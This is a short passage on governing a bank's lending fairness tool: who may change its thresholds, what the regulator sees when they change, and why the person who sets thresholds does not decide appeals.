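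Everyone in the table has some stake. The credit committee benefits when the bank lends profitably, so its chair might be tempted to loosen a fairness threshold after a bad quarter. The tool can block an unapproved change, but it can't judge the committee's reasons for an approved one, so the regulator should be able to see the old and new thresholds, the reasons for the change and its expected effect on each group. A small lender may have to give several of these roles to one person, but whoever sets the thresholds should never decide the appeals, because a successful appeal could be evidence against their own work.
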